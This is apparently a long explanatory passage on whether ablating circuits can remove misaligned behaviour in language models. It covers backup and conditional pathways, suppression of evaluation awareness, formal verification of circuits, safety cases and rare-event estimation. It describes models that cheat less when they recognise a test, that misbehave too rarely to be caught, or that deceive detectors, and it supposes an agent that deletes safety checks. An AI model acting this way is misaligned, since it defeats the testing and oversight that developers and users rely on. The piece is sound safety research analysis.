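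The clearest example of incomplete removal comes from a further experiment, in which Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to try to stop them writing to the subspace. Adding the subspace back triggered misalignment at the same strength as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97 per cent of it lay inside the region that the edit was meant to clear. The original pathway was still present, so a second one isn't needed to explain the result.

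### Twenty features blocked in six domains

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides the best evidence both that one intervention can generalise widely and that another pathway can replace a blocked one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the original model with one fine-tuned on bad financial advice and found 20 features at layer 20 that could both cause and reduce misalignment.

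They then fine-tuned the original model again, with a penalty for changing these features in the harmful direction. Let z_k be the activation of feature k in the model being trained, and b_k its activation in the original. For features that increase with misalignment, the training objective is:

total loss = task loss + λ × (average of the sum of ReLU(z_k − b_k)² over the blocked features)

The penalty applies only when a feature rises above its original level, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Features that decrease with misalignment are penalized instead for falling below their original level.

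Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked the same 20 features when they fine-tuned models in six domains, including law, careers and car maintenance. At one setting of λ, misalignment fell by 93 per cent on average, on prompts that had not been used to choose the features. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow training task fell by about 4 per cent. Blocking 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. The procedure also worked in two other models, with features chosen separately for each.

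Misalignment fell sharply once about 13 features were blocked. The three features added to go from 10 to 13 had little effect when blocked alone, so no single feature or small group explains the drop. This fits a behaviour that several features can support, so that it continues when only a few are blocked.

### How the misalignment came back

These results came from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. One model's misalignment reached about 32 per cent after two passes, compared with 40 per cent after one pass with no penalty. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again.

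They tested three explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The blocked features had changed meaning | Check whether the autoencoder still described the activations accurately | It did |
| Layers after the block had found a way around it | Freeze those layers during training | Misalignment still returned |
| Other features at or before the block had taken over | Search for new features, then block them too | Misalignment was consistently lower |

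The new search found 20 features that could steer the model, though less strongly than the original ones (an average score of 14 per cent, compared with 24). Blocking a larger set of 100 features from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training. This is good evidence of a second pathway, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu showed that the first was inactive and then identified part of what had replaced it. Their check on whether the features had changed meaning is weaker, because an autoencoder can describe activations accurately even if later layers use them differently.

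They also replaced the entire layer-20 activation with the original model's for each token the model generated, and misalignment fell to zero. On those prompts, the whole activation at that layer acted as a blocking set. But this is close to running the original model up to layer 20, so it would probably also remove much of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

The second pathway may not have existed when Ustaomeroglu and Qu first blocked the features. Further training could have created it or strengthened a very weak version of it. Either way, developers would have to repeat their tests after any further training, including fine-tuning by customers.

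### Misalignment that needs a cue

Further training can also make a model look safe without any ablation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1 per cent by fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on only 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an equally quick recovery in other models was largely an artefact of the length of the training answers. Once the researchers controlled for length, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

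*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious problem, found by changing the test prompts. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When they asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code training, the misaligned share rose to 25 per cent. Models first trained on insecure code could also remain misaligned on prompts with coding cues after further training on 10,000 examples of harmless conversation.

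This is how a conditional pathway would behave, but Dubiński and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. The cue may activate a separate set of components, or it may strengthen the same ones that produce ordinary emergent misalignment. Either way, a necessity test on the standard questions would have measured almost no misalignment even before the ablation. Researchers who report that an ablation removed emergent misalignment should repeat the test with prompts that resemble the harmful training data.

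### Toxicity, refusal and unlearning

Work on toxic text shows that a behaviour can become rare while its components stay in place. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied GPT-2 before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The model became less toxic, but the MLP weights that promote toxic words barely changed, with a similarity to the originals above 0.99. Researchers could still use these weights to produce toxic text. The explanation at the time was that small changes across the model had made these components less active.

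*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from changes to toxic neurons. The researchers identified up to 256 such neurons in each of several models, then set their activations in each original model to the values they had after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the reduction, so most of it came from changes elsewhere.

The experiment shows that suppressing these neurons is a poor explanation of what preference training achieved. It doesn't show how much toxicity would survive if the neurons were deleted, because the researchers reduced their activity only as far as DPO had. The result therefore doesn't establish that 76 to 97.5 per cent of the toxicity came from a second pathway.

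Similarly, researchers first attributed refusal to a single internal direction, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found several.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge, such as hazardous knowledge about biology, from a trained model. The knowledge may seem gone in tests but return after further training. One possible explanation is that the model already had a second pathway. Alternatively, the original components may have survived with their effects suppressed, as in GPT-2. The further training may also have created a new route, as it seems to have done in BLOCK-EM, or taught the model the same facts again. Comparing the edited model with one that never had the knowledge can help separate these cases. If the edited model regains the knowledge much faster than the other model learns it, some of the original knowledge probably survived.

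### Suppressing signs of test recognition

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment. Even a large set of prompts could miss an unsafe pathway that operates only when the model doesn't recognise a test, if the prompts all looked like tests. Researchers therefore suppress the model's internal signs of recognition and check whether its behaviour gets worse. This ablation is meant to reveal unsafe behaviour, not remove it.

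Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested steering on a model whose behaviour they already knew. They had trained it to write Python type hints, which label the kinds of data in a program, more often in tests than in deployment. When they steered it against recognising tests, it behaved during tests as it would in deployment. They had derived the steering direction from the model before this training, so the method didn't depend on knowing about the type hints.

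Real models are harder to assess. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering reduced the rate of test recognition in the reasoning model QwQ from 17.7 to 0.81 per cent on one set of prompts, and from 22.9 per cent to zero on a sample of harmful requests. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model may distinguish tests from deployment internally and rarely mention it. Suppressing what a model writes about tests therefore doesn't show that it has stopped recognising them.

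The effects on behaviour have also been inconsistent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier steering experiments in which the size and direction of changes in safety-related behaviour varied between models. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing recognition left the self-preservation score of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B nearly unchanged, while strengthening it lowered the score from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. This suggests that recognition can lower the score but wasn't lowering it much in the original test, though the suppression may have been incomplete.

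Anthropic ran similar experiments on its own models. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing signs of test recognition and related concepts made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from operators. Ordinary tests could therefore have made the model look safer than it was, at least for misuse. The suppression had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

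Test recognition has become more common since then. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes the model's behaviour. The 43 per cent could include choices that made the model look safer or less safe, as well as choices with no bearing on safety.

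A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed the model in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick test in one environment, and it changed the prompt instead of the model's activations. Still, a developer who tested an ablation only with that line in the prompt would see little of the cheating that the ablation was supposed to remove.

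## Can a circuit finding be turned into a proof?

The experiments described so far used a limited number of prompts, so the model could still behave unsafely on a prompt that nobody tested. Formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a continuous range. Researchers have begun to apply it to circuits, mostly in small image classifiers.

### What a verifier proves

A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a description of an unsafe output. If it proves that no input in the range produces such an output, the result holds even for inputs in the range that nobody has tested.

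A verifier can't run a network on infinitely many inputs, so it calculates limits on what the neurons can output. Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

An output above 1.5 counts as unsafe. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding their upper bounds shows only that y is at most 2, which isn't enough to prove safety. The verifier can then split the range of x at zero. The second term is 0 when x is positive, and the first term is 0 when x is negative. In both halves y is at most 1, so the network is safe.

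A large network may need too many splits. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every case as the networks grow. A verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown", and the network may or may not be safe.

### Proving that a circuit matches its model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to find circuits whose agreement with the full network they could prove. Write M(z) for the network's output on input z, and C(z, α) for the circuit's output when the components outside it have the activations α. A circuit is input-robust if, for one fixed choice of α,

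‖C(z, α) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the range Z

Here δ is the largest difference allowed. A circuit is patching-robust if, for a fixed input x,

‖C(x, α) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that an input in Z can produce

A circuit may pass a test with one replacement value and fail with another. Patching robustness addresses this with a proof that covers a range of replacement values.

Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues joined a copy of the circuit to the full network and treated the pair as one larger network. For input robustness, they gave both halves the same input and had the verifier check whether their outputs could ever differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, they ran the full network on a varying input z and fed the activations of its non-circuit components into the copy, which ran on x. The verifier then compared the copy's output with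 the full network's known output on x.

The search for circuits started with the whole network and tried to remove one component at a time, beginning with the last layer. One version allowed a removal only if the verifier could prove that the remaining circuit was still input-robust. The other checked only the sampled images, as an ordinary sufficiency test does. Each circuit had to work for three images, and the range covered every image whose pixel values were all within ε of those in one of the three.

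| Network's task | Components | ε | Average size, sampled search | Sampled circuits that held across the range | Average size, proved search | Average time, proved search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
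| Steering a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(The paper also gives 31 as the number of neurons in the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

The sampled search took less than a second, but in every network more than half of the circuits it found failed on inputs very close to images on which they had passed. This is strong evidence against generalising from a sufficiency test on a few inputs. The proved circuits held across the whole range and were only slightly larger.

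Results for patching robustness were similar. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed faithful across the range of replacements only 33 to 63 per cent of the time. These figures exclude cases where the verifier timed out, which were 31 per cent of the total for CIFAR-10. On the digit network, the proved circuits were also smaller, averaging 17 neurons compared with 19 or 20.

Wider input ranges need larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues increased ε from 0.01 to 0.05 on the digit network, the input-robust circuits grew from 16 to 29 of the 34 neurons. None of the sampled circuits held across the wider range.

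### From bounded disagreement to safety

A proof of this kind can support a safety guarantee for the intact model. Suppose that circuit C and model M differ by at most d in every output score, on every input in a range. Let s be the safe answer and u any unsafe one. In the worst case, the model's score for s is d lower than the circuit's, and its score for u is d higher:

M_s(x) − M_u(x) ≥ (C_s(x) − d) − (C_u(x) + d) = C_s(x) − C_u(x) − 2d

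If the circuit's safe answer leads by more than 2d throughout the range, the model's safe answer must lead too. With d = 0.1 and a circuit lead of at least 0.8, the model's lead is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With d = 0.5, the lower bound falls to −0.2, which doesn't guarantee that the model's safe answer leads.

The circuit doesn't have to be the only pathway, because the bound d applies to the intact model and so includes the effect of any parallel or conditional pathway on inputs in the range. If another pathway could make the model choose the unsafe answer on an input in the range, the circuit and the model would differ by more than d on that input, and the proof would have failed.

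All of this depends on agreement over every input in the range. Agreement on a million sampled prompts could support a statistical claim, but it would not prove agreement on the other prompts.

A necessity test adds nothing to this argument, because the model without the circuit does not appear in the inequality. A developer who planned to deploy that edited model would need a separate proof.

Hadad and colleagues' main experiments don't meet the conditions for this argument. For the three classifiers, they bounded only the score of the correct class, so the score of a wrong class could still differ by any amount. In a further experiment on the digit network, they bounded all ten scores with a tolerance of 4.0, and the circuits averaged 28 of the 34 neurons. To guarantee the model's answer, the circuit's top score would have to lead every other score by more than 8 throughout the range. A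 tighter tolerance would reduce the lead needed but would probably require even more of the network. In the main experiment, tightening the tolerance from 2.0 to 0.5 increased the average circuit from 16 to 22 neurons.

### Four grades of minimality

Researchers usually want a circuit with no superfluous parts. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of this, using a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR. The network has six components:

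v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

Its output is v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one component breaks it | All six components, which need v₁ but not v₆ |
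| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃}, although removing v₂ and v₃ together does no harm |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality with a circuit of five components, v₁ to v₅, but removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal too. Wang and colleagues' 2022 criteria also allow superfluous parts. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván showed that a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by those criteria even when a smaller circuit meets all three.

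Even the strictest grade doesn't make a circuit unique. The circuits {v₁}, {v₂, v₄} and {v₃, v₅} share no components, and each computes x₂ exactly. Suppose the unsafe behaviour is to output 1 when x₂ is 1. The circuit {v₁} passes the sufficiency test because it produces this behaviour on its own. It also passes the necessity test, because without v₁ the other two circuits cancel out and the network always outputs 0. But if a developer removed v₁ and a later edit disabled v₃ and v₅, the behaviour would return through v₂ and v₄. A circuit can therefore pass both tests on every input, and be as small as possible, while two other circuits for the same behaviour remain in the network.

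### Circuits and blocking sets

XOR causes this trouble because adding a component can break a faithful circuit. Faithfulness is monotonic if adding components never breaks it. In that case, a single pass that removes each component whose removal provably keeps the circuit faithful always ends with a subset-minimal circuit.

Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under three conditions. The verifier must check input and patching robustness together, the range of inputs supplying replacement values must include the range being tested, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in that range must count as possible. The last condition is hard to meet because a single input usually can't produce an arbitrary mixture of the activations from two others.

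When faithfulness is monotonic, there is a duality between faithful circuits and blocking sets, which share at least one member with every faithful circuit:

- The smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit.
- The smallest set that shares a member with every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set.

In the earlier example, where A and B together or C and D together produce U, the smallest blocking sets are {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}. No single component belongs to all four, but the two smallest circuits, {A, B} and {C, D}, each share a member with every one of them.

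Hadad and colleagues used this duality to check how small a circuit could be. For 50 images of digits, they searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, then calculated the smallest set that included at least one neuron from every blocking set they found. No faithful circuit can be smaller than that set, and some of the circuits from their one-at-a-time search were the same size. The calculation took thousands of verifier queries per image.

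A developer who wants to remove a behaviour needs the other half of the duality, which requires a list of every faithful circuit. Someone who knew only about {A, B} might remove only A. But under monotonicity, the verifier can check a proposed blocking set without that list, because a set is blocking exactly when the network without it is no longer faithful. With only A removed, the check would show that the network still produces U, and the developer would know to look for C and D.

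"Blocking" in Hadad and colleagues' sense is weaker than a safety guarantee requires, because a network counts as unfaithful if it differs from the original on even one input in the range. Suppose that A and B produce U only on English prompts, and C and D only on Welsh ones. A circuit that is faithful in both languages needs all four components, so {A} alone is a blocking set, but removing A leaves U untouched in Welsh. For a safety guarantee, the developer would have to prove that U occurs on no input in the range after the removal.

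### How hard is the search?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it can be to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, networks that contain only ordinary layers of neurons.

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size for one input | NP-complete |
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size for all inputs | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder still |
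| Find a set of limited size that shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard, for one input or for all |
| Find a sufficient circuit for one input and one neuron it can't lose | Fast |

NP-complete problems are hard in general, but researchers can translate them into a standard logic problem that has good practical solvers. This translation is much less likely to help with circuits that must be sufficient on every input, which a guarantee requires.

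Adolfi and colleagues call a set that shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit a "necessary circuit". This is a blocking set, so it must meet a much stricter condition than an ordinary necessity test. Finding a small one is hard even in shallow networks, and it remains hard under all five kinds of approximation they considered. They also show that counting the sufficient circuits in a network is intractable, so a developer can't expect a general method for listing every pathway.

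The fast task in the table produces a quasi-minimal circuit. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why common search methods, which remove components one at a time, often return circuits with superfluous parts that fail on new inputs. They also found a feasible way to look for backups within a small group of suspect neurons, by checking whether the output stays the same after removing each combination up to a given size. The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the group, so this could work for a dozen neurons but not for a whole model.

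These results describe the worst case, and real networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The difficulty lies in finding a small set. A developer can always block a behaviour by removing most of a network, but this also removes almost everything else the network does.

### Proofs about language models

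Transformers are harder to verify than simple image networks, partly because attention multiplies activations together. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved some properties of single heads in GPT-2 small. Using 60 indirect object prompts, they tried to prove that a head would still attend most to the same token if every number in the prompt's encoding changed by up to ε.

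They tested two of the duplicate token heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. With ε at 0.0005, the proof worked on all 60 prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other. The second head may still be stable on the other 59, because a proof can fail when its bounds are too loose. That head had shown the expected attention on only 36 of the unaltered prompts. Two heads that Wang and colleagues had not classified as duplicate token heads both passed on all 60, so a head can be stable without having that role.

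For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues estimated part of the error from samples and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor. They found no counterexamples, but the resulting bound isn't a full proof because it relies on that estimate.

The ranges are also very small. An ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest prompt with one token changed, according to Zhang and colleagues' calibration. Such a range contains no other prompt that a user could type. A proof over a small range is more useful for an image classifier than for a language model, because a slightly changed image is still an image.

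*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) covered a set of real prompts instead, but Somani had to rebuild the model first. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with simpler attention and activation functions, removed its LayerNorm steps, and replaced selected attention heads with short programs. The resulting three-connection circuit gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts. Somani also proved that no change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final residual stream would alter these answers. The full set of checks took 67 seconds.

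These proofs apply to the circuit with the rest of the network removed. Somani states that they do not verify the unmodified model or rule out redundant mechanisms in it. The method also did not find a smaller circuit for a very similar task, choosing the right closing bracket, because only a circuit with all 144 heads matched exactly.

In a smaller version of this experiment, Somani replaced a head with a program and retrained the model. The model performed well but no longer needed the program, because training had created a second pathway. A stricter training objective made the model need the program, but part of the mechanism moved to another head. For the larger model, Somani trained only the parameters whose effect disappears when the program is removed. This guarantees that retraining can't create a new pathway around the program, though an existing one could remain. A developer could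 use the same precaution when fine-tuning a model after removing a circuit.

Verification also needs a precise definition of "unsafe". This is simple for a digit classifier, where a wrong digit can count as unsafe. Harm from a language model is harder to define because it depends on the meaning of a long answer and how someone might use it. A developer could call the model unsafe if it scores a compliant first word above a refusing one. A proof of safety could then be correct even if the model refused in its first sentence and gave harmful instructions in its second.

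### Does a verifier need the circuit?

If a verifier can analyse a whole model, a developer could use it to check directly whether the model ever gives an unsafe answer. Hadad and colleagues' method takes more work because the combined network contains the full model as well as a copy of the circuit. The circuit therefore seems unnecessary for checking a single safety property on a single range.

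A circuit could save work if the developer had many properties to check. After proving once that the circuit and the model differ by at most d, the developer could check each new property on the smaller circuit alone. This would save little work on the digit network, where the circuits that bounded all ten scores contained most of the neurons.

An explanation of how a model works can make a proof about it shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Each model's single attention head attended more strongly to larger numbers and copied what it attended to.

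Gross and colleagues used this structure to avoid running every sequence. For example, they proved that if a model is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. They then wrote still shorter proofs that relied on more of the explanation:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
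| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use the model's basic structure | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof based on the model's basic structure needed about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, but it proved less. A proof has to assume that anything the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible value, which Gross and colleagues compare to a worst-case ablation. When several parts each have a small unexplained error, the proof must also assume that the errors combine in the worst way. In one case, the calculated error was therefore orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the proof useless.

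A proof that accuracy is at least 95.3 per cent leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the model might be wrong, although the models made mistakes on only about 13,000. That is a good result for a proof of average performance, but a safety guarantee has to cover every sequence. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds in proofs of the same kind, so better interpretability could narrow the gap between proven and actual accuracy. The explanation doesn't have to be unique, because the proof allows for the worst case in every part of the model that the explanation leaves out.

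*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes later proofs for small models trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and more general group operations. More detailed explanations again led to better bounds. Researchers wrote these proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. It proposes building proofs from crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but find features shared across layers. A proof would then not need a separate set of features for each layer.

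## What can the tests contribute to a safety case?

Formal proofs can't yet cover whole language models on the prompts people write, so a developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine weaker kinds of evidence. Other industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases were first formally introduced in the UK and are now used in fields from cars to health care. The people who write them keep them up to date from the start of a system's development until it goes out of service.

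### A circuit in a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it and evidence for each step of the argument. It should also address defeaters, which are ways the argument could fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code.

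We can adapt this example to a circuit. Suppose that the agent sometimes deletes safety checks from the code. Its developer finds a circuit for this behaviour and removes it from the version that RobotCorp will use. A simple safety case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The edited agent will not delete safety checks from RobotCorp's code |
| Argument | The agent deletes checks only by means of this circuit, and the edited agent doesn't have it |
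| Evidence | The circuit passed the necessity and sufficiency tests |
| Defeater | Another pathway can also produce the deletions |

Neither test can establish that a behavior depends only on the identified circuit, because the model could have another pathway that works only under certain conditions, such as in a programming language missing from the test prompts.

Other defeaters are that the agent may have recognised the tests, that the grader may have mistaken a deletion for harmless tidying, and that RobotCorp may fine-tune the agent later. RobotCorp can't investigate most of these without the developer's help. Barrett and colleagues found that customers would benefit from safety cases for the models they build on, but frontier developers don't currently provide them.

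Barrett and colleagues also ask anyone writing a safety case to identify their simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision. A circuit is a simplification because it leaves out most of the network. Calling it "the mechanism" may be true enough for deciding where to place a monitor, but not for claiming that nothing else can cause deletions, because that claim is about the part of the network that the circuit leaves out.

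### What 10,000 prompts can show

The developer could make a weaker claim, that the edited agent deletes safety checks on no more than a stated share of prompts. Suppose that the developer draws 10,000 independent prompts at random from those the agent will receive in use, and sees no deletions. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

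(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 prompts, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95 per cent of such tests would find at least one failure.

A model that answers a billion queries a day could stay within this bound and still fail 300,000 times a day. The true number might be zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need to test about 3 billion prompts without a failure.

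The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. Similar prompts weaken the result much more. If the developer wrote 100 versions of each of 100 prompts, and all versions of a prompt gave the same result, the test would contain only 100 independent results, and the bound would be about 3 per cent.

This test doesn't require finding a circuit, and the formula is the same for any model, edited or not. A necessity test can provide the same evidence if researchers ablate the circuit exactly as it is ablated in the released model, use fresh prompts drawn from the expected use, and record every failure instead of an average score. A sufficiency test adds nothing to the bound because it measures a different network from the released one.

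### When the prompts change

The bound applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Suppose the edited agent deletes safety checks whenever the code comments are in Welsh, and never otherwise. If 1 prompt in 100,000 has Welsh comments, a random sample of 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The test would then pass, and its bound would be correct, because the true failure rate is only 1 in 100,000. But if RobotCorp opened an office in Wales and 5 per cent of its prompts had Welsh comments, the failure rate would rise to 5 per cent, more than 160 times the bound.

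The bound limits how often the agent fails on randomly chosen prompts, but an attacker who knew about the trigger could make the agent fail every time by repeatedly sending one prompt that works.

A model could also evade testing by misbehaving very rarely. A model that misbehaved on 1 prompt in 100,000 would usually pass a test of 10,000 prompts, but at a billion queries a day it would misbehave about 10,000 times a day. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test of whether a model can misbehave rarely enough that testers never see it, but often enough that it happens at least once in a larger deployment. Anthropic put little trust in the results because the test had clearly failed to draw out the model's full ability.

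### Estimating very rare outputs

Researchers are looking for ways to estimate such small probabilities without running billions of prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set up a simple version of the problem, which is to estimate how likely a model is to give a particular token the highest score when prompts are drawn from a known distribution.

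One approach, importance sampling, searches for prompts that produce the rare token and then corrects for the search. If the search makes a type of prompt 1,000 times more common than usual, each success on that type counts as a thousandth of a success. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) instead splits each activation into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different prompts. A thousand activations give a million combinations, but the method assumes the two parts are independent, which may be wrong.

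Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break the rare event into a series of more common ones. Let s be the rare token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model chooses the rare token when s is above zero. They set rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero, and multiply the probabilities of passing each one:

Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × …

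If there are seven thresholds and the chance of passing each is one in ten, the probability of passing all seven is one in 10 million. At each threshold, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly, so it doesn't have to keep sampling until a one-in-10-million event occurs by chance.

Parulekar and Liu compared the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using tokens whose probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton had measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion samples from each of eight prompt distributions.

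| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling over prompts | Often finds no example of the rarest tokens and estimates zero |
| QLD | Estimates are too high, especially for the rarest tokens |
| Rising thresholds | Less biased overall, but more scattered, with some estimates far too low |

The ranking depended on how heavily the scoring penalised estimates that were too low. Rising thresholds did best on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the third when high and low estimates were penalised roughly equally. QLD did better when low estimates were penalised much more heavily. The second scoring suits a safety case because an estimate that is too high wastes effort, while a mistaken estimate of zero could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

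These methods are still far from solving RobotCorp's problem. They estimate the probability that a model outputs a single token, but an agent can delete a safety check in many ways, each of which takes many tokens. Like the sampling bound, the estimates also depend on the distribution of prompts, so they no longer apply when it changes.

Parulekar and Liu also describe work by Angell and colleagues, who use steering to make harmful answers to a fixed prompt more common, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Components found by ablation might be useful for the same purpose. But if the steering activates only one pathway, it will seldom produce answers that depend on another, and the estimated rate of harmful answers may be too low.

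### Could full understanding provide assurance?

Some researchers hope to go well beyond estimating a failure rate and understand a model fully enough to list every pathway to an unsafe behaviour and choose a blocking set. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this kind of ambition in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A deceptive model can give whatever answers will pass a test, so its behaviour is an unreliable guide to its aims. Developers also have to discover jailbreaks one at a time, but they might be able to block all of them systematically if they could see inside the model.

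Amodei compares the goal to an MRI scan that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Such a scan would fall short of a guarantee, as would Anthropic's target of reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027. The task is also very large. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had found about 3 per cent at most, and they still had to work out how the features combine into circuits.

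Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to share this hope, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is on course to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence. One reason is that researchers who find no circuit for deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90 per cent, or even 99.99 per cent, of a model would be enough.

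A reader replied that developers could run only the part of the model they understood. This is a good idea in principle, because it would remove any hidden pathway outside that part, and the sufficiency test would then measure the system people used. But another reader objected that no published explanation accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it covered. A model built from such explanations would probably lose most of its abilities.

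Deception is also hard to test for. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers can't measure a detector's reliability without examples that they are reasonably confident are real strategic deception. A model that plays a deceptive character because it was instructed to may not provide such an example. The necessity test also needs examples of the behaviour, because calculating its score involves dividing by how strongly the intact model shows that behaviour. If the model never shows it during testing, ablation has no behaviour to remove and the score is undefined.

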